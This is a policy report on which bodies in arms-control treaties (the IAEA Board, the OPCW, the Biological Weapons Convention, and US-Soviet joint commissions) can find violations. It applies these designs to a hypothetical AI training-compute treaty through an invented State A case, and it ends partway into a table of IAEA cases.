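# Who should find violations of an international AI agreement: how arms-control treaties divide the power

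## What a finding of non-compliance is and who can make one

In arms-control treaties, states promise to limit or give up certain weapons, materials or activities. A state that keeps its promise while its rivals cheat may be worse off, so many treaties create an international body to check on the parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in states that have renounced nuclear weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical sites and oversees the destruction of stockpiles. Researchers have begun to design similar arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI), such as a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that extreme shared risks can lead even rival powers to cooperate, though perhaps only if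 each can verify that the others comply.

In this report, a finding of non-compliance is a formal decision that a party has failed to meet an obligation, made by a body that the treaty empowers to do so. Verification produces evidence, and somebody then has to decide whether it shows a violation. A treaty's drafters could give this power to the inspectors, a committee of governments, a vote of all the parties or a panel of independent experts. They could also give it to nobody and leave each government to decide for itself.

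### Six powers that a treaty can separate

Finding a violation is one of six powers that drafters can hand to different bodies. In rough order of use, they are:

1. Collecting data. Under START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side watched the other by satellite and kept inspectors around the clock at certain facilities, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*.
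2. Establishing facts, or fact-finding, which means working out what happened without ruling on whether it broke the treaty. The OPCW sends fact-finding missions to look into alleged violations.
3. Reporting the evidence to whoever must act on it. IAEA inspectors report to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to its Board of Governors, a group of member states.
4. Referring a concern or a finding to another body, which then decides what to do. In February 2006 the IAEA's Board decided to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council.
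5. Finding a violation. The same Board had declared Iran in non-compliance in September 2005.
6. Responding. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, a step that the IAEA has no authority to take.

The Board found Iran in non-compliance months before it referred the case, but a referral can also come before any finding, since a body with no power to make a finding can still refer a suspicion.

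Attribution is the part of fact-finding that establishes who carried out a prohibited act. Soil samples may show that somebody released a nerve agent in a town without showing which army did it. Attribution is also close to a finding of non-compliance. If a treaty forbids the use of a weapon and investigators name the state that used it, a political body has little left to decide. Drafters who don't want inspectors to judge compliance therefore have to specify whether inspectors may name anyone.

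Vague drafting on these boundaries makes it easier for an accused state to contest the process. Iran claimed that its referral had no legal basis because the inspectors had never concluded that there was "non-compliance". Goldschmidt (2009), who had headed the IAEA department that runs inspections, rejected this claim in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. He argued that the wording of the inspectors' report is irrelevant because the formal finding is a separate step that only the Board can take.

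### From an anomaly to a material breach

Much of what inspectors discover never leads to a finding of non-compliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, distinguishes discrepancies, which are inconsistencies that the agency and the state readily resolve, from anomalies. An anomaly is a circumstance that could point to the diversion of nuclear material to weapons or the misuse of a facility, or that could keep the agency from drawing a conclusion. It may have an innocent cause. If the anomaly remains after the state has had a chance to explain it, the inspectors have a doubt about compliance, meaning they can neither confirm a violation nor rule one out.

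Non-compliance is the violation itself, and it can exist without a finding. In 2004 the IAEA's Board learned that South Korea had failed to report enrichment experiments and other nuclear work. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding, although Goldschmidt thinks South Korea was clearly in non-compliance.

Specialists disagree about how serious a violation must be to count as non-compliance. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its safeguards agreement (the agreement that lets the agency inspect its nuclear material), with no minimum level of seriousness. Carlson reserves the term for a material breach serious enough to warrant the Security Council's attention. Goldschmidt counts any failure to declare nuclear material if it lasted a long time or the state deliberately concealed it, but he accepts that the IAEA's Board may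 decline to make a formal finding where the circumstances do not warrant one.

If a treaty defines non-compliance as any violation, the body responsible for findings must either make them over paperwork or ignore its own rule. If only grave violations count, its members have to agree on gravity before they can make a finding, and a member friendly to the accused state can always argue that the matter is too small. Drafters could reduce these problems by letting the body find minor violations without having to refer them anywhere.

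In general treaty law, Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a "material breach" as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or a breach of any provision that the treaty needs to achieve its "object or purpose". On its face, this definition depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation. Under an agreement that caps training runs, a run slightly over the cap would violate the central provision, while a long delay in registering a small data centre might violate only a secondary one.

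A material breach of a multilateral treaty gives the other parties certain rights:

- If they agree unanimously, the other parties may suspend or end the treaty, either with the defaulting state alone or among all of them.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state.
- Any other party may suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position of every party.

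The right to suspend one's own obligations fits arms control well, and would fit an AI agreement, because a promise not to build something loses much of its purpose once a rival is building it.

### What a finding changes, and what it leaves as it was

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives no one the power to judge whether a material breach has occurred, so a party may invoke one on its own assessment. Under Articles 65 and 66, it must then notify the other parties of the measure it proposes and its reasons, and wait at least three months except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after twelve months, any of them can start a conciliation procedure through the UN Secretary-General. So when a treaty gives nobody the power to find violations, each government can still make its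 own accusations, and the accused can deny them.

A finding replaces those competing claims with one answer from an agreed source. Its legal consequences depend mostly on the treaty, because any provision the parties have written for a breach takes precedence over Article 60. Under the IAEA's Statute, for instance, the Board must call on the state to remedy the non-compliance at once, and must report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. A finding may also indirectly affect the rights in Article 60. Under Article 45, a party can lose the right to invoke a breach if it knows the facts and carries on as though the treaty were intact, and after a public finding any party would struggle to claim that it did not know. But a finding of non-compliance is not automatically a finding of material breach, unless the treaty equates the two.

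The political effects are less well defined and probably larger. Fischer and Szasz, in *IAEA safeguards sanctions*, point out that once the Board has reported non-compliance to the agency's members and the General Assembly, every country has notice that it may need to react. A government that wants to impose sanctions can then cite an international body's decision instead of only its own intelligence, and the accused state has to argue with that body as well as with its rivals.

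A finding does not by itself shut down a plant or oblige the Security Council to act, and it need not lead to punishment. Goldschmidt gives the example of Libya, which admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme. The Board found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004, reported the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for correcting its non-compliance. The following month the United States stopped applying one of its sanctions laws to Libya. In January 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council.

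### Who the bodies are, and four ways to divide the work

Most treaties with a verification system have some version of the same three bodies. The secretariat is the permanent international staff, including the inspectors, under a director-general. The board or council is a smaller group of member states that makes decisions between meetings of all the parties. The IAEA's Board has 35 members, and the OPCW's Executive Council has 41. The conference of the parties is the meeting of every state that has joined, which for the OPCW is 193 states. It usually elects some or all members of the board or council. Membership rules can be politically important. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 seats on the IAEA's Board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, while the General Conference elects the other 22 with regional balance in mind.

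Some treaties set up far fewer institutions. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and its parties address suspicions through consultation and cooperation. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on a joint commission that decided by consensus, so it could not make a decision unless the state under suspicion agreed.

With these organs drafters have built four main arrangements.

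| Arrangement | Who may find a violation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referral only | No treaty body; parties discuss a concern or pass it on | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Split power | Inspectors establish the facts; a council and a conference share the judgement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Board of states | A limited group of governments | IAEA Board of Governors |
| Board of independent members | Individuals who do not sit as delegates of their governments | Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases |

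A standing board with direct findings power is a permanent board that can find a violation without a vote of all the parties or of an outside body. Its members can represent governments, as at the IAEA, or be independent. Who sits on the board and what it may decide are separate choices, and people who call for "an IAEA for AI" do not always say which they mean.

### A hypothetical case: State A

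The following case is invented. It gives each arrangement the same facts to work on.

Suppose an international agreement bans AI training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer), a limit that appears in one published proposal. State A has declared a site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and said it uses the site only to answer users' requests with existing models, not for training. The inspectorate has power sensors at the site and taps on the network between the chips, and three weeks of records look like training. State A replies that the chips were running scientific simulations, but it withholds the logs that would show which programs ran.

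The inspectors first need to know whether the site could have broken the limit in that time. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI training. Real workloads reach only part of that peak, so the calculation assumes 40%.

- Peak rate of the site: 10,000 × 989 × 10^12 = 9.89 × 10^18 operations a second
- Rate at 40% utilisation: 0.4 × 9.89 × 10^18 ≈ 3.96 × 10^18 operations a second
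- Three weeks in seconds: 21 × 86,400 = 1,814,400
- Total: 3.96 × 10^18 × 1,814,400 ≈ 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The site could have done about seven times the permitted amount. At that rate it would have passed 10^24 FLOP in roughly 70 hours, whereas the Vienna Convention normally requires three months' notice before a party may respond to a breach. The conclusion depends little on the 40% utilisation figure, since about 6% over three weeks would be enough to exceed the limit.

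But the arithmetic gives only the site's capacity, and having that capacity is not a violation. Serving models or running a simulation could also keep the chips busy for three weeks without breaking the ban. Even if the chips were used for training, the limit applies to a single run, and eight separate runs of 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP would add up to the same total with each one under the limit. An inspector can perhaps establish how many runs there were, but somebody needs the authority to interpret the agreement and decide whether eight closely related runs count as one.

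The technical evidence also has limits. Baker and colleagues describe how network taps could expose discrepancies between declared and actual uses, and how power meters could help check that declared workloads add up to the expected total. But they warn that this kind of analysis still faces unsolved technical problems and that states could probably get around it until research advances.

State A may have committed up to three violations, each requiring different proof. It may have trained a model above the limit, which is the most serious violation and the hardest to prove. It may have made a false declaration, and its own defence supports this, because it says the site ran scientific simulations after declaring that the site only served existing models. It may also have breached a duty to cooperate by withholding the logs, if the agreement contains such a duty. Baker and colleagues note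 that drafters could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, or treat it as grounds to presume that the state is hiding a substantive one.

State A might have a legitimate reason for refusing, since logs can reveal code, data or commercial secrets. Carlson offers a workable test from nuclear inspections. A state with reasonable grounds to deny access temporarily must help find another way to satisfy the inspectors, and it counts as refusing if it does not make that effort in good faith. For instance, State A could let the inspectors analyse the logs on a secure computer at the site, so that no code leaves the building. If it rejects that too, the inspectors still cannot prove that any training took place, and the case passes to whichever body the agreement has named.

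## Treaties whose bodies can only discuss or refer a concern

Under some arms-control treaties, State A's case would go to a meeting that can do little more than discuss it. The parties question each other, and some treaties let them complain to the UN Security Council. Each government then decides for itself whether there was a violation. The Biological Weapons Convention works this way, as did the main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow.

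### How the Biological Weapons Convention handles a suspicion

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had 184 parties in 2022, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Article V obliges the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving "any problems" with the treaty, but contains no procedure for doing so. The parties added one at their review conferences, which normally take place every five years. According to *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations*, a 2022 briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the parties recognised in 1986 that any party may request a consultative meeting, and agreed in 1991 that the meeting should convene within 60 days of the request.

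A suspicion can now go through four steps:

1. The worried state asks the other for an explanation. They can do this privately and need not report the exchange to anyone.
2. If the answer does not satisfy it, the state asks Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, which act as the Convention's depositaries, to call a formal consultative meeting of the parties.
3. Under Article VI, a party that "finds" another party in breach may complain to the Security Council, and should attach all possible evidence.
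4. The Council may open an investigation. Every party has promised to cooperate with one, and the Council must inform the parties of the results.

*The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) points out that a state may go to the UN Security Council without first consulting anyone, and that the Convention has no way of returning a case to the parties if the Council fails to resolve it.

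Article VI mentions only the finding that the complaining state makes for itself. The consultative meeting cannot make a finding, but it can refer a case. Zanders (2022), in *Treaties are like Roses*, notes that the parties accepted in 1991 that the meeting, as well as any single party, could lodge a complaint with the Council.

The Convention also produces very little evidence for anyone to judge. The parties invite each other to submit annual reports on their biological activities, and 99 did so in 2022, but no joint body analyses the reports. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the Convention, and defectors exposed it. The United States had raised one clue, a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, in direct talks with Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military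 had caused the outbreak.

In 1972, as Zanders recounts, the legal scholar Jozef Goldblat thought that a duty to consult was redundant between friendly states and useless between states that were at war or would not cooperate. The parties have since held two formal consultative meetings, and both times the accuser and the accused were adversaries.

### Cuba's complaint against the United States

In October 1996 a US fumigation aircraft used against drug crops flew over Cuba, with permission, on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman. About two months later Cuban authorities found an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, and linked it to a cloud of smoke from the aircraft. Cuba asked the United States for an explanation, rejected the one it got and took the matter to several UN bodies. On 30 June 1997 it invoked Article V.

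The parties met behind closed doors for three days in August, with a British ambassador in the chair. Cuba and the United States had 30 minutes each to present their case. Several delegations said they could not reach a conclusion that quickly, so the meeting gave governments a month to send written observations, and about a dozen did. Several of those governments thought the evidence did not support the allegation, while others remained unconvinced or found it hard to draw a conclusion in the time available. On 15 December the chair reported that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", citing the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

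Cuba had asked for an investigation. The United States opposed one, saying it had already explained the facts. Zanders observes that Cuba could still have asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate, under a separate mechanism for alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, and that the United States could have sought an independent DNA analysis to establish where the insects came from. Neither did, and Cuba let the matter drop.

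The hearing neither proved nor disproved the allegation, though UNIDIR reasonably calls the episode a procedural success because both governments were heard. Zanders thinks more time and expert advice would not have settled the allegation, since any conclusion needed a consensus that included both Cuba and the United States.

### Russia's complaint against Ukraine and the United States

In June 2022, less than four months after invading Ukraine, Russia sent Washington a list of questions about Ukrainian laboratories that had received US funding. It alleged that the laboratories were doing work the Convention prohibits. The United States replied that the attached documents were largely unreadable and asked for legible copies. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a formal consultative meeting.

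Eighty-nine parties took part in the meeting, which did most of its work in September. Ukraine and the United States answered the allegations Russia had notified them of, but the Russian delegation kept raising new ones. Zanders reports that on the first day of the September session Russia was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome. Most participants did not accept Russia's case, and the meeting ended without consensus.

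In October Russia lodged the first Article VI complaint in the Convention's history. The UN's disarmament office told the Security Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that it lacked both the mandate and the resources to investigate. Russia used this admission to dismiss the office's assessment. So the lack of a fact-finding body can hurt an innocent state as well as protect a guilty one. Ukraine and the United States could deny the charge, but no inspectorate had the authority to clear them.

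Russia's draft resolution would have set up a commission of experts from the 15 members of the Council. Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused, would have had seats, but Ukraine, also accused, would not. The commission was to report by 30 November, less than a month after the vote. Some members asked for a precise mandate and working rules, but Russia reportedly did not consider their requests. On 2 November, Russia and China voted in favour, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. All 10 non-permanent members abstained, as they had agreed beforehand, partly to avoid showing divisions among themselves.

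### Where the talks on compliance stand in late 2026

In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol to fix these weaknesses, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States said it could not accept the result. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), an eyewitness report by the analyst Richard Guthrie, notes that without the consensus requirement the talks could have continued, as a number of delegations wanted.

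The 2022 review conference set up a working group that also operates by consensus. Its mandate covers compliance and verification along with six other topics. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025 and had still not finished it after further sessions in February and August 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) gives an official calculation that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, including almost all the sub-paragraphs on what verification discussions might cover.

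Agreement on each paragraph is provisional until the delegates accept the whole report, and some of the hardest disputes remain. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the direction of the talks at recent sessions. In August the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" arrangements, and the chair set aside the question of whether the follow-on bodies must decide by consensus. The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, doubts in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that the progress in August was enough to finish on schedule.

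Even if the delegates agree on everything in December, the draft on compliance would only create another working group, open to all parties, to discuss verification. The group would have no inspectors and no power to find a violation.

### Why a referral can stop at the Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, any decision needs nine votes in favour. A permanent member can veto a decision on a matter of substance by voting against it, but cannot veto a procedural decision.

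Russia's 2022 draft got two votes, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it. The Council's president announced that it had not received the required number of votes and did not mention a veto. Zanders takes this as a sign that the Council treated the question as procedural. If he is right, nine members could in future open an Article VI investigation over the objections of the accused state, even if that state is a permanent member. But the president's wording is weak evidence, because a draft with fewer than nine votes fails anyway, and a permanent member's negative vote then doesn't count as a veto. Zanders himself reports that lawyers for at least one permanent member considered the matter substantive.

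The Convention's negotiators knew about this problem. An early draft came with a proposed Council resolution that would have declared the Council ready to act on complaints and ruled out a veto. They dropped the resolution before the Convention was finished.

A permanent member can therefore usually block action against itself or an ally, as Russia did in 2017 when it vetoed an extension of the inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria. The IAEA's referral of Iran led to sanctions because all five permanent members allowed them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the veto's effect on sanctions, so that a single permanent member could restore them. Without a similar provision, an AI agreement that relied on referral to the Council would be weakest against the United States and China, the two states whose compliance probably matters most.

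The difficulty remains even with inspectors if the Security Council alone judges whether a state has complied. Iraq in 2002 and 2003 is the clearest example. In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations and offered it a final opportunity to comply. Under the resolution, false statements in Iraq's declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. The inspectors were to report any interference or failure to comply, and the Council would then meet to consider the situation.

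Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, reported their findings on Iraq but did not declare a further material breach, because he regarded that as a decision for the Security Council. In January 2003 he told the Council that Iraq was giving access to sites but did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In February his experts concluded that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and he ordered Iraq to destroy it. Iraq had destroyed about 70 of the missiles before the inspectors left in March.

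The Council never made that decision. The United States and the United Kingdom sought a second resolution, dropped it when France said it would vote against it, and went to war on their own reading of the first. Investigators later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The inspectors had done useful work, and their caution about what they could not prove turned out to be justified. But the arrangement did not stop two governments from acting on their own judgement once the Council had split.

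### Commissions made up of two rivals

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided outside bodies altogether. Each major treaty had a joint commission for questions about compliance:

| Treaty | What it limited | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Standing Consultative Commission |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Special Verification Commission |
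| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear weapons and their launchers | Bilateral Consultative Commission |

The commissions had no neutral chair or casting vote to break a deadlock. Wasil and colleagues describe the similar commission under START I as a confidential forum of diplomats, military officers and technical experts. If the two sides disagreed, each government reached its own conclusion. The United States did this fairly formally, because the executive branch reports to Congress on whether other countries are keeping their arms-control commitments. When the US government "found" a Soviet or Russian violation, it was making a national judgement that did not bind the other side.

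The commissions did settle some smaller disputes without either government having to admit a violation. In the 1970s the United States raised its suspicion that the Soviet Union was testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviet Union objected to shelters that the United States had put over missile silos during construction, because they made the silos harder to watch by satellite. The United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

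### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A large radar in the interior could also have helped guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty prohibited. In 1983 US satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointed north-east across Soviet territory.

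The two governments agreed that the radar existed but disagreed about its purpose. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The United States answered that the radar's design and orientation matched those of Soviet early-warning radars. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and in 1985 it called the radar a violation without qualification. The Soviet Union made its own accusations about US radars in Greenland and Britain. The Standing Consultative Commission had no means of deciding between the two accounts.

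The Soviet position then changed slowly. In 1987 Moscow let a group of US congressmen visit the site, and it suspended construction. In 1988 the United States warned that it might declare a material breach and refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar. The following month Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been an open violation of the treaty.

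The American finding was correct, and the violation ended without the treaty collapsing. The commission gave the two sides a place to talk, but US pressure and the change of leadership in Moscow probably did more to end the violation. The six years did relatively little harm because the radar was an enormous building that satellites could watch, and the Soviet Union never finished it.

### The 9M729 missile

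On-site inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence when it began to suspect that a new Russian cruise missile violated the treaty. In July 2014 the State Department formally found that Russia had violated its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile within the banned ranges. It did not publicly identify the missile, and Russia said it did not know which missile the United States meant. In late 2017 a US official gave the Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it broke the range limit.

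The Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving anything. Russia made counter-accusations, including that US missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles.

In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. The treaty allowed some tests from fixed launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia had combined the two kinds of test to make a long-range missile look legal. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres, but nobody could determine the range from an empty canister.

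US allies gradually accepted the American finding. In July 2018 NATO's leaders called a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment". In December, more than four years after the finding, NATO's foreign ministers stated that the missile violated the treaty. The United States declared a material breach that month. In February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice required for withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations in response. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

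It is unclear whether a neutral finding in 2015 or 2016 would have saved the treaty. Russia might have rejected the finding, and the Trump administration also disliked the treaty because it did not restrict China. A neutral body might have shortened the period in which other governments had to choose between American and Russian claims, but only if it had access to the missile or to the American intelligence.

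### New START and its end

New START had working inspections and data exchanges for most of its life, but the two sides paused inspections at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia later refused to let them resume. In January 2023 the US government found Russia in non-compliance for refusing inspections and for refusing to convene the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which, according to Wasil and colleagues, had not met since October 2021. The US did not accuse Russia of building too many weapons. Russia suspended its participation the next month, though both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits.

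New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but an informal promise would not have restored the inspections or the commission. The episode shows a practical weakness of a forum that needs both sides to attend, since a state can avoid questions about its compliance by staying away.

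### The case for leaving the judgement to states

Governments have kept choosing this design, and they have some good reasons. Two roughly equal rivals may not trust any third party to judge a matter on which their survival could depend. Each can also enforce the treaty itself, by building more weapons if the other cheats. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, and found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. That figure reflects what governments were willing to sign and doesn't measure how well it worked.

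A second reason is that a government can act on intelligence without revealing how it got it. A state that must persuade an international board may have to hand over satellite images or intercepted messages, and board members from other countries, possibly including the accused, would learn what that state can see. The bilateral treaties protected this kind of monitoring directly. They contain all ten clauses in the dataset that forbid interference with national technical means (a state's own satellites and other sensors) and all seven that prohibit concealment. The 9M729 dispute shows the drawback of secrecy, because the less the United States revealed, the less reason other governments had to believe it.

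Inspections can also expose secrets. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. Monitors who checked chip inventories, network traffic and workloads could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support its security agencies. Two rivals might let each other learn this on equal terms but refuse to let a wider body do so.

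The strongest argument for this design may be that a government can more easily correct a mistake, or stop something it should not have started, if no public body has condemned it. The disputes of the 1970s over the air-defence radar and the silo shelters fit this pattern. But the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile suggest that private talks work less well when the accused state values the disputed system and has a plausible alternative explanation.

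These arguments are also weaker when there are more parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that bilateral exchanges would not be enough for a multilateral AI treaty, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and a neutral secretariat's conclusions are harder to dismiss as political. A bilateral US–China agreement would avoid some of these problems, but the article in War on the Rocks notes that it would still need cooperation from other states that host chips and cloud services.

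### State A under this design

Suppose State A's main rival, State B, reads the inspectors' report on the 10,000 chips. If the agreement has a two-state commission, State B raises the matter there in private. State A may be more willing to cooperate than it would be in public, and might let State B's experts examine the logs on a secure computer at the site. If the chips were running simulations, the dispute could end within days, with a corrected declaration and no embarrassment.

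If State A was training a model, it would have good reason to delay. It could repeat its explanation, accuse State B of something similar or stop attending meetings. The commission would be unable to settle whether eight closely related runs count as one, just as its Cold War predecessor could not settle the purpose of a radar. State B would have to make its own finding and then choose between tolerating the breach and leaving the agreement. Smaller parties with little or no intelligence service would have to decide which of the two to believe.

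A procedure like that of the Biological Weapons Convention would bring in those other parties, but slowly. Cuba's case took 168 days from the formal request to the chair's letter. In that time State A's site, computing at about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, could do another 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 57 times the limit for a single run. The United States could wait six years for an admission about a half-built radar, but State A's site could pass the limit in under three days, and the model would be easy to copy and move once trained.

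State B could skip the consultation and go directly to the Security Council. It would have better evidence than Cuba or Russia had, because the agreement's inspectors recorded the power use and network traffic themselves. But the records do not prove that training took place, and the Council would have to decide how to interpret State A's refusal to hand over the logs. If State A is a permanent member or a close ally of one, the Council would probably make no decision.

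## The nuclear agency's board, which finds violations itself

The IAEA's Board of Governors can find a state in non-compliance over that state's objections and without asking the UN Security Council. It has done so seven times since 1991, against six states, including twice against Iran. The Board made its second finding against Iran in June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until September 2026.

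### Article XII.C, step by step

The power comes from Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the treaty that founded the agency in 1957. The drafters were thinking of countries that received reactors or nuclear material through the agency, so the text refers to "recipient" states. The agency now applies the same procedure to countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and accepted inspections under it. The procedure runs as follows:

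1. The inspectors check the state's accounts of its nuclear material and determine whether the state is complying. They report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board. The Statute gives him no power to hold it back.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred.
4. If it has, the Board calls on the state to remedy it at once.
5. The Board reports the non-compliance to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
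6. If the state does not put things right within a reasonable time, the Board may suspend the agency's assistance and call for the return of material and equipment. The agency may also suspend the state's rights as a member.

Goldschmidt notes that the Board can make the finding, call for a remedy and report the case at the same time or one after another. The Statute sets no deadline for any of these steps.

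Losing the agency's assistance matters little to a state that doesn't depend on it, so the report to the Security Council is potentially the most forceful step. In *Safeguards Noncompliance*, Goldschmidt (2010) called the international response to non-compliance the weakest link in the system and put most of the responsibility on the Board and the Council.

The board finds few violations compared with the amount of inspection. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year and could draw conclusions about 179 states, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

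### Who sits on the Board

The outgoing Board designates 13 of the Board's 35 members each year, and the General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Governments have argued about this formula since before the agency existed. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, writes that the 1955 draft Statute proposed 16 members, only six of them elected. Israel commented that no major international organisation used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body. India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and produce "a colonial situation". Belgium, then a major uranium producer, replied that producers deserved guaranteed seats because the agency could not exist without them.

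In 1956, twelve governments agreed on a Board of 23 members from eight regions. Amendments enlarged the Board in 1963 and 1973. Another amendment, adopted in 1999, would raise the number to 43, but it has not entered into force, although the agency's membership has kept growing.

All five permanent members of the Security Council sit on the Board in practice, but none of them has a veto there. Russia and China voted against the findings on Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2025, but both passed. A finding needs only more votes for than against, so the outcome can depend on who holds the elected seats that year. Some elected members have had reasons to be lenient. The Board later made findings against both Libya, which had voted against the finding on North Korea in 1993, and Syria, which had voted against reporting Iran in 2006.

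The Board holds regular sessions in March, June, September and November, and a short extra one after the General Conference in September. It can also meet urgently, as it did on 2 March 2026, when Grossi addressed a special session two days after a new war with Iran began (IAEA, 2026).

### Do the inspectors or the governments decide?

Under Article XII.C, both the inspectors and the Board can claim the power to judge compliance. The inspectors are responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", while the Board must act on any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". An accused state can therefore argue, as Iran did over its 2006 referral, that the Board cannot act until the secretariat concludes that there was non-compliance.

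Goldschmidt's reply that only the Board can find non-compliance fits the Board's practice better. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had failed to meet its obligations and had breached its safeguards agreement, but did not use the term "non-compliance". In September 2005 the Board declared that the failures and breaches in that report constituted non-compliance. It used nearly the same wording in 2025.

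A Director General has good reasons to report the facts without declaring a violation. The next inspection depends on the state's cooperation, and governments find it harder to dismiss a laboratory result than a legal accusation. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira 2026) describes the secretariat's role as technical, says the Board's decision can be political, and warns that confusing the two endangers the agency's credibility.

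The drawback of a cautiously worded report is that the Board can treat a violation as a mere concern. If inspectors had to state whether each failure broke the agreement, governments that disagreed would at least have to explain why.

Specialists also disagree about how much freedom the Board has once it knows the facts. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, but only after the Board has found it. Neither the Board nor the General Conference has tried to agree on a definition of non-compliance, and Alvira presumes that governments wanted room to deal with unusual cases.

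Carlson's definition would leave the Board less room to delay its report. By making a finding, the Board would already have decided that the breach is grave enough for the Security Council, so a long gap between the finding and the report would be hard to justify.

Goldschmidt would limit the Board's discretion differently, by having the Security Council adopt generic resolutions in advance that would apply to any state the Board finds in non-compliance. A clear definition of non-compliance would then be essential, because the Board's finding would have automatic consequences. Those consequences might also make governments more reluctant to vote for a finding.

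### The cases

The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year. The finding against Iran in 2025 makes seven. The table also includes South Korea, where the Board considered the evidence and made no finding. Votes are listed in the order for, against and abstaining.

| State and date | Evidence | Vote | What followed |
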